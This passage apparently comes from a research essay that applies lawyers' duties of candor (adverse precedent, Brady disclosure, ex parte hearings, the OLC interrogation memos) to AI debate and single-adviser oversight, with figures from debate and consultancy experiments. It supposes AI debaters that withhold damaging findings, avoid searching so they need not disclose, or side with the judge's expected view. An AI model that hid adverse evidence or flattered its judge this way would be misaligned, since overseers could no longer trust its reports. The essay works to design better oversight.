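The committee saw no need for lawyers to cite every relevant decision on a settled question. On a new question with little authority, the duty may be broader. Once lawyers have cited an adverse decision, they may argue that the court decided it wrongly or that its facts were different.

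### Lawyers who kept quiet

Alaska convicted David Tyler of felony drunk driving because he had two earlier drunk-driving convictions. His lawyer, Eugene Cyrus, wanted to undo the earlier convictions. The appeal depended on whether the latest offence would still be a felony if the state then convicted Tyler of the same two offences again. Cyrus argued that it would not, because those convictions would be new. The Alaska Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument in 1998, in a case about a driver called McGhee who had lost his licence. Cyrus had been McGhee's lawyer, but he did not cite the decision. The state's lawyer had not found it. The judges found it themselves and noticed that Cyrus had argued the case.

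Cyrus replied that the decision did not control Tyler's case because it concerned a licence, not a crime. A trial judge had agreed with him four months earlier. In *Tyler v. State* (2001), Judge David Mannheimer accepted that Cyrus's view was reasonable but still found a violation. A decision can be directly adverse even if a lawyer reasonably believes that the court will not follow it. Mannheimer quoted the legal scholars Geoffrey Hazard and William Hodes, who pointed out that lawyers can distinguish almost any adverse precedent, so a duty that excluded distinguishable precedents would be trivial.

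The court fined Cyrus $250 for failing to cite the case and for falsely stating, without checking the record, that Tyler had gone to trial. Cyrus asked the court to reconsider, arguing that "directly adverse" was so vague that lawyers would rarely know when it applied. The judges refused, partly because he had raised the point too late. His criticism of the test is fair, but it does little to excuse him, because he had argued the uncited case himself.

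In *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988), lawyers for Porky's, a Florida lounge, asked a federal court to block a county ban on nude entertainment in places that served alcohol. Florida's highest court had recently made such bans easier to defend by deciding that the state had passed its special powers over alcohol to local governments. One of the lawyers had taken part in that earlier case, but their memorandum did not mention it. The trial judge penalised them under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the penalty.

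The opposing side later cited the missing decision, but the appeals court did not accept this as an excuse. The lawyers could not rely on somebody else to correct them, especially as the judge might have issued an order before hearing from the county. They were entitled to argue that the decision did not apply, but they did so only when they faced the penalty.

In the third case the opponent had already cited an adverse precedent, so Rule 3.3(a)(2) did not apply. People suing over a fatal road accident in Mexico wanted an American court to hear their case. The appeals court had already sent a nearly identical case abroad. The defendants cited that decision repeatedly, but the plaintiffs' lawyer mentioned it in neither of his briefs. Posner (2011), in *Gonzalez-Servin v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote that a lawyer may ask the court to overrule or distinguish such a precedent but may not ignore it.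 He called the ostrich "not a proper model for an appellate advocate." The judges imposed no fine, but they treated the lawyer's silence as conceding that the two cases were alike and ruled against his clients.

These penalties are mild. Embarrassment and lost credibility probably deter lawyers more than a $250 fine, since lawyers appear before the same judges for years. The Federal Bar Association's *The FBA Ethics Minute* describes a case in which lawyers withheld an appeals decision because they thought they could distinguish it from their own case. The case settled at once, their own firm paid part of the settlement, and the judge decided that the payment, their apology and their embarrassment were punishment enough.

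### Why law and not facts?

A lawyer who knows of an eyewitness the other side has missed generally need not mention the witness, but must tell the court about controlling legal authority directly against the client's position if opposing counsel has not cited it. This difference has several justifications.

Most importantly, a mistake about the law can affect later cases. Mannheimer explained that when a lawyer withholds an adverse decision, the best outcome is that judges or their clerks waste time finding it. At worst, they miss it, issue a decision that conflicts with it, and bind later courts to the mistake. A factual mistake, such as whether a driver ran a red light, mostly harms the people in that case. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's comment to the rule describes legal argument as a "discussion" whose aim is to determine which legal premises apply, and such a discussion needs all the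 important premises. According to Mannheimer, British barristers must cite all relevant law, whether or not it helps them.

Confidentiality is another reason. A general duty to report damaging facts would destroy it, but a published court decision is nobody's secret.

The opposing side can also obtain facts itself. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. *Rediscovering Discovery Ethics* argues that, with limited exceptions, advocacy should begin only after discovery has fully disclosed the facts. In practice, lawyers dispute what they must hand over, and discovery in criminal cases has traditionally been narrower.

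Yet judges need help with facts at least as much as with law. They can research the law without the lawyers, as the Alaska judges did, but cannot search a client's files. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, complained that courts wait passively for whatever the parties present and often don't suspect that anything is missing.

Some information is neither law nor a client's secret. Fortune, in *A Proposal to Require Lawyers to Disclose Information About Procedural Matters*, imagines a criminal trial in which the judge forgets to swear in the jury and only the defence lawyer notices. If the error would overturn any conviction, the lawyer could keep it as a "hole card" to play only if the jury convicts. The lawyer's silence would protect no confidence, but it would give the client a second chance and waste a trial. Fortune would require lawyers to disclose matters of this kind.

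### The judge who wanted lawyers to disclose facts

Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, originally a lecture to New York lawyers, argued that the adversary system "rates truth too low". He estimated that trial advocates are engaged in a search for truth about half the time, and then only by coincidence. He also observed that historians, geographers and doctors look for facts without appointing two partisans to fight over them. His draft of a new disciplinary rule would have required a lawyer, unless a legal privilege applied, to do three things:

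- tell the court and opposing counsel about relevant evidence and witnesses that the lawyer did not intend to use;
- prevent or report untrue statements by a client or witness, and omissions that made their statements misleading;
- question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth, including details that qualify what they have already said.

The draft also treated lawyers as knowing whatever they would have learned through reasonable diligence. Frankel had seen how lawyers avoid learning inconvenient facts, for instance by not listening to a client's tape recordings. He borrowed the draft's wording on misleading omissions from a rule on selling securities, and remarked that lawyers could surely meet the standard they had set for their business clients.

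Frankel had serious doubts about his own idea. He asked why clients would pay a lawyer whose loyalty was divided between them and the truth, and whether advocates would lose their energy if they had to judge their own side. He also worried that the idea would weaken lawyers who protect people against the state. He conceded that the duty to hand over evidence might be "visionary or outrageous, or both".

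The University of Pennsylvania Law Review published the lecture in 1975 with replies by Monroe Freedman, the defender of client confidences, and Richard Uviller, another law professor. Freedman repeated his objection more than twenty years later in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, where he argued that an essential function of the system is to maintain a free society in which individual rights are central. On that view, some loss of truth may be acceptable. Frankel answered in 1999 that Freedman had steadily obscured the question of how courts find out what happened.

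For civil cases, where nobody faces prison, Frankel suggested requiring all parties and their lawyers to disclose evidence that favours their adversaries. In response, *The Privilege Retained* argues that this would in effect abolish both lawyer-client privilege and the duty of confidentiality in civil litigation.

The ABA was rewriting its rules during these years. In January 1980 its drafting commission, known as the Kutak Commission after its chairman, Robert Kutak, released a discussion draft that would have required lawyers to disclose more than the old code did, but stopped well short of Frankel's general duty. Kutak's *Evaluating the Proposed Model Rules of Professional Conduct* presented the draft as ideas to discuss, not positions the commission would defend aggressively. *In Support of the Proposed Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (McKay, 1981), written by a member of the commission,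 defended the draft and cited Frankel's lecture.

Trial lawyers organised against it. A foundation published a rival code, with Freedman as the reporter responsible for drafting it, according to the National Civil Justice Institute's *American Lawyer's Code of Conduct*. The American College of Trial Lawyers also opposed the commission. It objected to a proposal to let lawyers reveal a client's fraud, according to its president's report in the College's *The Bulletin* (2001), so the fight was not mainly about adverse evidence. But Frankel had met the same objection, that clients must be able to trust their lawyers. The rules that the ABA adopted in 1983 require lawyers to volunteer damaging facts only when the other side is absent from the hearing.

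Most of these objections don't apply to an AI debater, which has no client to protect. Frankel's worry about energy still applies, because a debater trained to win might search less thoroughly if it had to hand over whatever it found.

### Lawyers for the government

Prosecutors already have a duty close to the one Frankel wanted. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said that his companion had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see the companion's statements, but prosecutors withheld one in which the companion admitted the killing, and a jury sentenced Brady to death. The U.S. Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence from an accused person who asks for it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Frankel suspected that the Court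 had included the condition that the accused ask for the evidence in order to keep the duty narrow. Later decisions dropped that condition and treated evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

The duty makes sense for a prosecutor, whose client is the public. The public gains nothing from convicting the wrong person, and the police can usually collect far more evidence than the accused can. But the prosecutor is the first to decide what is material, and a prosecutor convinced of a defendant's guilt will tend to think that contrary evidence would not have mattered.

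The Solicitor General, who represents the United States in the Supreme Court, has a reputation for candor that makes silence about unfavorable information especially harmful. In 1942 the army imposed a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast and then forced them from their homes. Gordon Hirabayashi and Fred Korematsu, both American citizens, disobeyed and challenged their convictions. The government argued that there had been no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. But Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had reported that only a small share of Japanese Americans posed any threat and that the authorities could deal with them individually.

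Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, warned Solicitor General Charles Fahy that keeping Ringle's report from the justices might amount to suppressing evidence. Fahy's brief did not mention the report, and in 1943 the Court unanimously upheld Hirabayashi's conviction. In Korematsu's case, the army claimed in an official report that Japanese Americans had signalled to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had found no basis for this, and Ennis and a colleague drafted a footnote to alert the Court. The War Department objected, and the final footnote was too vague to reveal the contradiction. The Court upheld Korematsu's conviction six to three.

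Researchers found the documents decades later, and federal courts threw out both convictions in the 1980s. In 2011 Neal Katyal, then Acting Solicitor General, published "Confession of Error", a statement about Fahy's conduct. He wrote that the special trust the justices place in the Solicitor General requires "absolute candor".

Hirabayashi and Korematsu had capable lawyers, but the adversary system still failed because those lawyers could not find out what was in the government's files. An AI debater has more in common with Solicitor General Fahy, who argued the government's side, than with a private lawyer. It may have read documents that neither its opponent nor the judge has seen, and a judge who can't check its claims may trust it because it seems knowledgeable. A prosecutor's duty under *Brady* protects only the accused, but neither side of a policy debate deserves special protection,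 so both debaters should have the same duty to disclose.

### What would count as adverse authority in a value debate?

No published protocol for AI debate seems to require debaters to volunteer information that hurts their own side. The three candidate rules below extend the lawyers' rule by analogy and don't describe anyone's current practice. The table shows how each rule applies to Study B. The studies and the requirement in the city's transport plan are invented.

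| What the debater would have to disclose | Example | Does it bring out Study B? |
|---|---|---|
| A known finding that undercuts a factual premise of its case | Traffic was down only 6 per cent after three years | Yes |
| A standard that the judge has adopted | The transport plan says a new charge must cut traffic by at least 10 per cent for three years | Not by itself, but it shows why the study matters |
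| The strongest opposing moral consideration | Poorer drivers would give up a larger share of their income | No |

The first candidate treats a study as Rule 3.3(a)(2) treats a court decision, and Formal Opinion 280's questions apply almost unchanged. The judge should clearly consider a three-year result when deciding whether to adopt a lasting charge. A reasonable judge who found Study B afterwards would feel the debater had lacked candor. The debater would therefore have to mention the study, but could then argue that its method was poor or that even a 6 per cent cut is worthwhile.

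Opinion 280 covers propositions on which a lawyer expressly relies. The debater could escape such a duty by never mentioning traffic, and most people would still assume that a traffic charge reduces traffic. The duty should instead cover any factual premise that the debater's conclusion needs, stated or not. If the debater argued for the charge purely to raise money, Study B would matter less, but the judge would probably still want to know about it.

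The knowledge condition is easier to apply to a debater than to a lawyer. The courts could be sure that Cyrus knew the McGhee decision only because he had argued the case. Researchers can look for evidence of what a debater knew in its document log and in the answers of a copy with no assigned side.

A standard the judge has adopted is the closest match to law. If the city's council has approved the transport plan, the plan's 10 per cent requirement binds the judge in roughly the way a statute binds a court. A debater for the charge who knew about the requirement would have to cite it, and could then argue for an exception. The requirement also determines which facts are important, since a fall of 6 per cent does not meet it. Without such a requirement, the two debaters might disagree in good faith about whether the drop from 18 to 6 per cent matters much.

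Past decisions by the same judge might also count. Suppose she rejected a rise in bus fares last year because it would have taken a larger share of poorer people's income. The debater for the charge could fairly be required to mention this, as a lawyer must cite an adverse precedent, and then explain why driving is different. But people are entitled to change their minds about what is fair, so her earlier decision should have less force than a precedent in court. Telling debaters too much about the judge is also risky, because the models that Carro and colleagues studied in 2025 often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. It would be safer to write down the standards that apply and give both debaters the same list.

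The third candidate works worst, although it looks the most natural for a value question. Any competent opponent can think of the argument about poorer drivers without being shown a document, so a duty of disclosure adds little. A debater rewarded for winning would also pick the objection it could answer best. It might say that the strongest objection to the charge is the cost of installing cameras, and then show that the cameras are cheap. To check whether that objection really was the strongest, researchers would need an agreed ranking of moral considerations, and if they had one they would hardly need the debate.

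### Objections to a wider duty

A trial judge must follow the state's highest court, but nobody is bound to follow Kant or the majority of a panel of ethicists. A rule requiring debaters to cite adverse moral authorities therefore fails, except where the judge or the city has adopted a standard. The lack of a binding authority is much less of a problem for factual findings, because researchers broadly agree that, for example, a three-year measurement is better evidence of lasting effects than a one-year measurement. Where there is no such agreement, the ABA chapter's treatment of decisions from other states offers a modest rule. A debater that cites the first-year result of a traffic scheme should also cite the third-year result of the same scheme, but it need not cover every other scheme.

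Another worry is that debaters would have too much to disclose. Suppose the debater for the charge has read 300 documents, of which 40 bear on traffic, and it plans to use five. Under the first part of Frankel's draft, it would have to report the other 35, since they are relevant evidence that it does not intend to offer. With turns of about 200 words, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, it would have no room left to argue. But perhaps only two of the 35 contradict a premise of its case in a way a judge would consider important. The narrower test would require it to disclose only those two. The researchers could also exempt these disclosures from the word limit, so that they don't take space from the argument.

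Under the narrower test, each debater still decides what is important, and it has the same interest in underestimating importance as a prosecutor has under *Brady*. A partial remedy is to have a separate copy of the model, with no assigned side, answer Opinion 280's three questions for a sample of documents. The debater would lose reward for omitting anything the copy consistently judged important.

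A duty to disclose might also make opponents lazy, because each side could wait for the other to report the evidence against itself. Frankel noticed that lawyers dislike sharing their work with a "laggard" opponent. Suppose that each debater finds Study B with probability 0.6 if it searches hard and 0.2 if it doesn't, that the two searches are independent, and that debaters always obey the duty. Without a duty, the judge hears about Study B only if the debater arguing against the charge finds it.

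| | Judge hears about Study B |
|---|---|
| No duty, opponent searches hard | 60 per cent |
| Duty, both search hard | 84 per cent |
| Duty, only one searches hard | 68 per cent |
| Duty, neither searches hard | 36 per cent |

In this example, the judge is better off with the duty even if the opponent stops trying, and worse off only if both debaters stop trying. That could happen, because the duty gives the debater for the charge a reason not to look for evidence. It could use any evidence that helped its case but would have to disclose any that hurt it, so it may prefer not to know. Some lawyers avoid a client's recordings for the same reason.

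Frankel proposed holding lawyers responsible for what they should have known. AI debates allow a simpler solution because researchers control the debaters' searches. Researchers can require both debaters to run the same number of searches, including some for evidence against their own side, before either starts writing.

Researchers can also copy discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over its documents, by giving each debater everything that the other has opened. Study B would then reach the debater against the charge, who would certainly use it. This is probably the most useful change, and it would raise a privacy or secrecy problem only if the documents were sensitive. The duty would still be needed, because a debater could open hundreds of irrelevant documents to bury the one that matters, as lawyers sometimes do with boxes of paper. Requiring debaters to point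 out adverse findings would make the shared log usable. They would also still have to disclose damaging facts that they remember from training and have not looked up.

If the two debaters are copies of one model, what one remembers from training the other probably remembers too. If the effects of traffic charges tend to fade, the copy arguing against the charge may already know this and will say so without the other having to disclose it. The duty then matters mainly for documents that only one copy has opened. But copies may also search in the same way. If they always both find Study B or both miss it, the judge hears about it 60 per cent of the time with or without a duty, and the duty no longer raises that to 84 per cent. Neither copy can disclose a study that both have missed, so researchers who worry about this would need an opponent built on a different model, or a person who searches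 separately.

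## What does an advocate owe when nobody argues the other side?

The city's judge hears only one side about Study B, and courts sometimes hear only one side of an entire case. Lawyers may ordinarily be partisan because an opponent will answer them, so they lose much of that freedom when there is no opponent.

### Hearings with one side missing

In an ex parte hearing, a judge hears one party without the other, usually because the matter is urgent or because warning the absent party would defeat the purpose. For example, a company that suspects a former partner of stealing may ask a court to freeze his bank account before he can empty it.

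The Nebraska Judicial Branch's text of Rule 3.3(d) requires a lawyer at such a hearing to tell the court all the material facts the lawyer knows that will enable it to make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse." According to the comment, the judge must give the absent party just consideration, and the lawyer must supply the facts the judge needs to do so. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes the judge as "wholly dependent" on the lawyer who appears. Frankel wanted a similar duty of disclosure for every trial.

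The rule doesn't settle whether a lawyer must reveal a client's secrets in a one-sided hearing. Under Rule 3.3(c), the duties about false evidence and fraud override confidentiality, but that provision doesn't mention one-sided hearings. Texas limits the duty to unprivileged facts, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 3.03 Candor Toward the Tribunal*. An AI debater with no client doesn't need that exception.

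English courts require more than Rule 3.3(d) does. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988). Robbers had stolen gold worth about £25 million from the Brink's Mat warehouse at Heathrow, and the company was trying to trace the proceeds. In December 1986, without warning the people affected, it obtained an injunction that stopped Stephen Kay and a company he part-owned from disposing of the proceeds of a property deal in London's docklands. Brink's Mat had not told the judge that Kay had apparently been frank with its loss adjusters, which suggested he might not have known about any stolen money.

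Lord Justice Ralph Gibson said that an applicant must disclose every fact that is material for the judge to know, and that the court, not the applicant, decides what is material. The duty also covers facts that the applicant would have discovered by making proper inquiries. How thorough those inquiries must be depends on the case, the likely effect of the order on the absent person and the time available. The judges decided that Brink's Mat had innocently broken the duty, but they kept the injunction because the first judge would have granted it anyway.

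In the High Court's *Tugushev v Orlov* (2019), Mrs Justice Carr described the duty of full and frank disclosure as what a court requires in return for departing from the principle that it hears both sides. The party who appears must draw the court's attention to the evidence and arguments that the absent party would foreseeably want to raise, and handing over documents is not enough. Carr added that the party need not analyse every point that might arise. RPC's *Full and frank disclosure means more than just putting relevant matters* quotes another court's test, under which an applicant must disclose "that which, if present, the defendants would have wanted the Court to know".

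Advocates may still argue their case in hearings where nobody argues the other side. Alexander Tugushev, who wanted a freezing order against his former business partner, had been to prison for fraud. His affidavit gave the charge, the $3.7 million involved and the six-year sentence, but claimed that the charge was false and politically motivated. His opponent complained that he should have described the strength of the evidence, which included police recordings. Carr, who ruled on the complaint, thought it would have been better to say more, but found that Tugushev had done enough because the judge at the hearing knew about the conviction and could draw his own conclusions.

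Many hearings fall between a full contest and one with no opponent. In Stinson's *Dear Ethics Lawyer*, a lawyer asks about an urgent hearing where the opponent's newly hired attorney knows nothing about the case yet. The text of Rule 3.3(d) applies only to ex parte proceedings, but the judge in this hearing would get little more help than if the opponent had stayed away.

In the English High Court's *Meadow Designs Limited v Rishco Leisure Limited* (2022), partners in a golf club redevelopment thought they had given the other side proper notice of a hearing because they had misunderstood the rules on service. The judge therefore held them to the duty of full disclosure. He found that they had broken their duties but narrowed the injunction instead of cancelling it. In the Court of Appeal's *Astor Asset Management 3 Limited & Ors v Ricardo Benjamin Salinas Pliego* (2025), a businessman had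 obtained three orders, one without notice, one on very short notice and one on informal notice. Both sides argued the appeal as if the duty was essentially the same for all three. The barrister Lauren Godfrey takes a slightly different view in Gatehouse Law's *The duty of full and frank disclosure in worldwide freezing orders* (2019), describing the duty after informal notice as "attenuated, but continuing".

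### Advisers and lobbyists

When a client asks a lawyer for advice, Model Rule 2.1 requires the lawyer to exercise independent professional judgement and to be candid. The lawyer may raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as legal ones, and the comment warns against holding back advice because the client won't like it. If a business owner asks whether a contract is enforceable and three decisions suggest it isn't, the lawyer should tell the owner about them, even if a good advocate could argue that none of them applies.

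Model Rule 3.9 covers lawyers who speak for a client before a legislature or an agency that is making policy, and its comment also mentions municipal councils. This is probably the closest legal equivalent to a policy debate. These lawyers must disclose that they are appearing for a client and must follow Rule 3.3(a) to (c), including its rules on false statements and adverse authority.

But Rule 3.9 leaves out Rule 3.3(d), so a lawyer who is the only speaker at a council meeting generally doesn't have to volunteer damaging facts. It also leaves out the ban on stating personal opinions. According to the comment, lobbyists who are not lawyers can address the same meeting without following any of these rules, which is a reason not to burden lawyers much further.

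| Setting | Must the lawyer volunteer unfavourable law? | Must the lawyer volunteer unfavourable facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with an opponent | Yes, if it is controlling, directly adverse and the opponent has not cited it | Generally not |
| One-sided hearing | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if material |
| Legislature or council | Yes, on the same conditions | Generally not |
| Private advice | Yes, as far as candid advice requires | Yes, as far as candid advice requires |

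The freedom that Rule 3.9 gives lawyers makes some sense before a legislature, which has staff, can call its own witnesses and hears from angry constituents. The same rule would be a poor one for an AI system that is a council's main source of information. The duty to say whom one speaks for is still worth keeping. If the company that would run the traffic cameras supplied the AI system, the councillors should know that before they hear the system's case for the charge.

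### The interrogation memos

Advisers can also write like advocates when nobody argues the other side. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, tells the president and federal agencies what the law allows. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, and many of the opinions are secret.

In 2002 the CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda, and wanted to know how harshly it could question him. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to torture people abroad. On 1 August Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo that his deputy John Yoo had largely drafted. They advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death." They took these words from statutes about emergency medical care. They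 also argued that Congress could not constitutionally use the statute to stop interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief.

A second memo issued the same day approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. CIA interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. In March 2003 Yoo sent the Defense Department a memo that applied much of the same reasoning to military interrogations.

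The 2002 memo on the torture statute did not cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the best-known Supreme Court decision on conflicts between a president and Congress. The Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. The statute made Congress's will on torture clear, so Jackson's opinion was an obvious obstacle to Bybee and Yoo's argument. Yoo later explained that earlier opinions from the office had not applied *Youngstown* to foreign affairs and national security.

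David Luban, the critic of the adversary system excuse, told a Senate subcommittee in 2009 about another omission, a 1984 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a Texas deputy sheriff who had helped force confessions from prisoners by nearly drowning them. The judges repeatedly called the practice torture.

If Yoo had been writing a court brief and his opponent had missed *Youngstown*, Rule 3.3(a)(2) would probably have required him to cite it. But he was advising a client, so Rule 2.1 was the main standard. In July 2009 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that Yoo had intentionally violated his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded that duty. The office wanted to refer both men to their state bars for possible discipline.

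David Margolis, a senior career official in the department, overruled the finding of misconduct in January 2010. He agreed that the two lawyers had shown poor judgement and overstated the certainty of their conclusions. But he thought the investigators had not identified a clear standard that bound the lawyers in 2002, partly because they relied on guidance written later. He feared that ideology had clouded Yoo's view of his duty to his client, but accepted that Yoo sincerely held his extreme views of presidential power.

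Margolis's decision exposes a weakness in any rule based only on an adviser's sincerity. An adviser can honestly believe in a conclusion and still leave out the best reason to doubt it. A duty to disclose contrary authority is easier to apply, because a reader can check whether the memo deals with *Youngstown* without knowing what Yoo believed. Likewise, if an AI adviser sincerely favours the traffic charge and doesn't mention Study B, a reader can check for that omission without knowing what the AI believes.

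The memo was also secret until the Washington Post published it in June 2004. Lawyers outside the government then attacked it, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month.

### One AI adviser or two debaters

AI researchers study one-sided advice through consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and a judge may question the model. They usually choose the answer at random, so the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates one system's output without hearing from a critic.

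The first comparisons used questions about passages that the judges could not read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue over such questions, and human judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help.

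Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and added questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when they assigned the sides at random. But unless the debaters could see a text the judge could not, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. When the models chose their own side, debaters convinced judges of wrong answers less often than consultants did. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

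In the early experiments, judges had little reason to hold strong opinions about the passages. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, used a subject on which people already disagreed, COVID-19. It took 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 volunteers, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Each session had three rounds in which the judge could ask questions, and the judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

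Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy. Mainstream judges accounted for most of the difference between the two formats. Their accuracy dropped from 63 to 56 per cent after a consultancy, while that of sceptical judges rose from 59 to 64 per cent. The sceptics reached 69 per cent after a debate, but that advantage over consultancy could be due to chance. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, though only with AI judges.

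The average for consultancy doesn't show how much judges' accuracy depended on the side the consultant was assigned. The table shows how often judges ended with the right answer.

| | Judge began with the right answer | Judge began with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 90 per cent (135 sessions) | 75 per cent (83 sessions) |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 49 per cent (140 sessions) | 19 per cent (90 sessions) |

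A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had initially been right to change their answer. Overall, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, but only 37 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

These figures also show how often a single adviser must be right to match debate. If an adviser is right with probability *q* and judges react as they did here, their accuracy is 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*). This equals the 70 per cent that judges reached after debates when *q* is about 0.7. With an adviser that was right nine times out of ten, judges would do better than with debate, at about 79 per cent. Comparing debate with a random consultant therefore understates how well judges would do with an adviser that tries to be right. But people want oversight because they do not know how often the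 adviser is right, and on contested questions they may never find out.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which found that debate improved human judgements, also tested consultancy. The researchers chose ten little-known subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and made sure that about half the judges in each condition began with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side, in three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each person judged one debate or consultancy.

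Debate raised accuracy by about 16 points, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it finished about nine points ahead. Accuracy rose further when the researchers combined the judgements of small groups by voting and gave confident judges more weight, from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy significantly.

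AI judges reacted differently. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. After a debate, judges with the true belief became slightly more accurate (from 91 to 93 per cent) and judges with the false belief became less accurate (from 13 to 8 per cent), so hearing both sides mostly confirmed what they already thought. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent among judges with the true belief and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent among those with the false one. Debate helped some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent with the same kind of instructions. But the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model with no instructions about what to believe, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. An opponent can protect a judge only if the judge can follow the exchange, and many weaker models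 apparently can't.

All these experiments scored judges against known answers, which value questions don't have. Researchers could still measure how far a judge moves towards whichever side the adviser is assigned. In the COVID-19 consultancies, the judge and the consultant agreed in 50 per cent of sessions at the start, as expected when sides are assigned at random, and in 73 per cent at the end. The same count for a value question would show how strongly a lone adviser sways people, but not whether the adviser sways them towards a worse answer.

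### A duty that grows as the opposition weakens

Rule 3.3 switches from one duty to another when the opponent is absent, but AI debates could use a graded duty. The weaker the opposition, the more a debater should have to disclose. No one seems to have tested this.

A simple calculation shows why it might work. Suppose hearing about a finding is worth *v* to the judge, reading about it takes time and attention worth *c*, and the opponent will raise it anyway with probability *s*. Disclosure adds something only when the opponent would not have raised the finding, so it is worthwhile if (1 − *s*)*v* is greater than *c*. The table applies this to Study B and two other invented findings, with *c* set at 1.

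| Finding against the charge | Worth to the judge | Opponent finds 90 per cent | Opponent finds 50 per cent | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study B: most of the fall in traffic had gone by the third year | 30 | Disclose (3) | Disclose (15) | Disclose (30) |
| A survey in which some shops lost trade | 6 | Leave out (0.6) | Disclose (3) | Disclose (6) |
| Slightly more parking in streets just outside the zone | 1.5 | Leave out (0.15) | Leave out (0.75) | Disclose (1.5) |

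A debater facing a strong opponent can leave out minor findings, though not Study B, but a debater with no opponent has to report everything worth the judge's time. It should also follow the English rules by searching properly for unfavourable evidence and making the arguments the missing side would have made.

The debater has an interest in misjudging both *s* and *v*, so others should estimate them. Researchers could estimate *s* by planting findings in practice debates and counting how often the opponent raises them. They could ask people with no stake in the debate to estimate *v*, in keeping with the English principle that the court decides what is material.

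Researchers could test the rule by running the same debates with an equal opponent, a weaker one, one that has seen only half the documents, and no opponent. They would require full disclosure in half of the debates. If the reasoning is right, disclosure should improve judges' factual answers a lot when there is no opponent and only a little when the opponent is strong. If it helps about equally in every case, designers should drop the scale and always require full disclosure, which would be easier to check. Researchers should also count how often judges side with the debater, because admitting weaknesses might lead judges to trust it more than they should.

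### A council with one adviser

If the city council abandons the debate and asks a single AI adviser whether to adopt the charge, the adviser has no opponent, so the full duty applies. It must report Study B as well as Study A, and the transport plan's standard for a lasting cut in traffic. It should search equally hard for evidence for and against the charge, and tell the councillors what it looked for and didn't find. If the transport department has instructed it to make the case for the charge, the councillors need to know that too.

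On fairness, the adviser should give the best argument that poorer drivers would make, including the figures from Study C, and the best reply, perhaps that everyone should pay the same fee for the same road. A councillor may then ask what the adviser itself would do. A debater should decline to answer, but its reasons mostly don't apply to the adviser, because the council has asked for independent judgement, as a client does under Rule 2.1. The adviser could answer and still leave the weighing to the councillors, for example by saying that the charge fails the plan's own test, and that an exception makes sense only if they think a 6 per cent cut is worth the burden on poorer drivers.

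Even a very candid adviser can't fully replace an opponent. English courts accept one-sided hearings partly because the absent party can later challenge the order, and that party has good reason to look for what the applicant left out. Within weeks, Kay and his company applied to cancel the Brink's Mat injunction. In Tugushev's case, two employees sorting old files before an office move found signed declarations that appeared to contradict his account of his shares. The people who would pay the traffic charge have no such chance to challenge it unless the council creates one. The council could make a provisional decision, publish the adviser's report with the list of documents it opened, and give a drivers' group or a different AI model a month to look for omissions.

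If they find one, the council needn't automatically abandon the charge. English judges sometimes cancel an order they would have granted anyway, to deter other applicants from hiding facts, but this can harm someone with a good claim. With an AI adviser, the council can reconsider the charge on its merits and leave the developer to penalize the adviser in training.

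## Do duties of candor help judges decide better?

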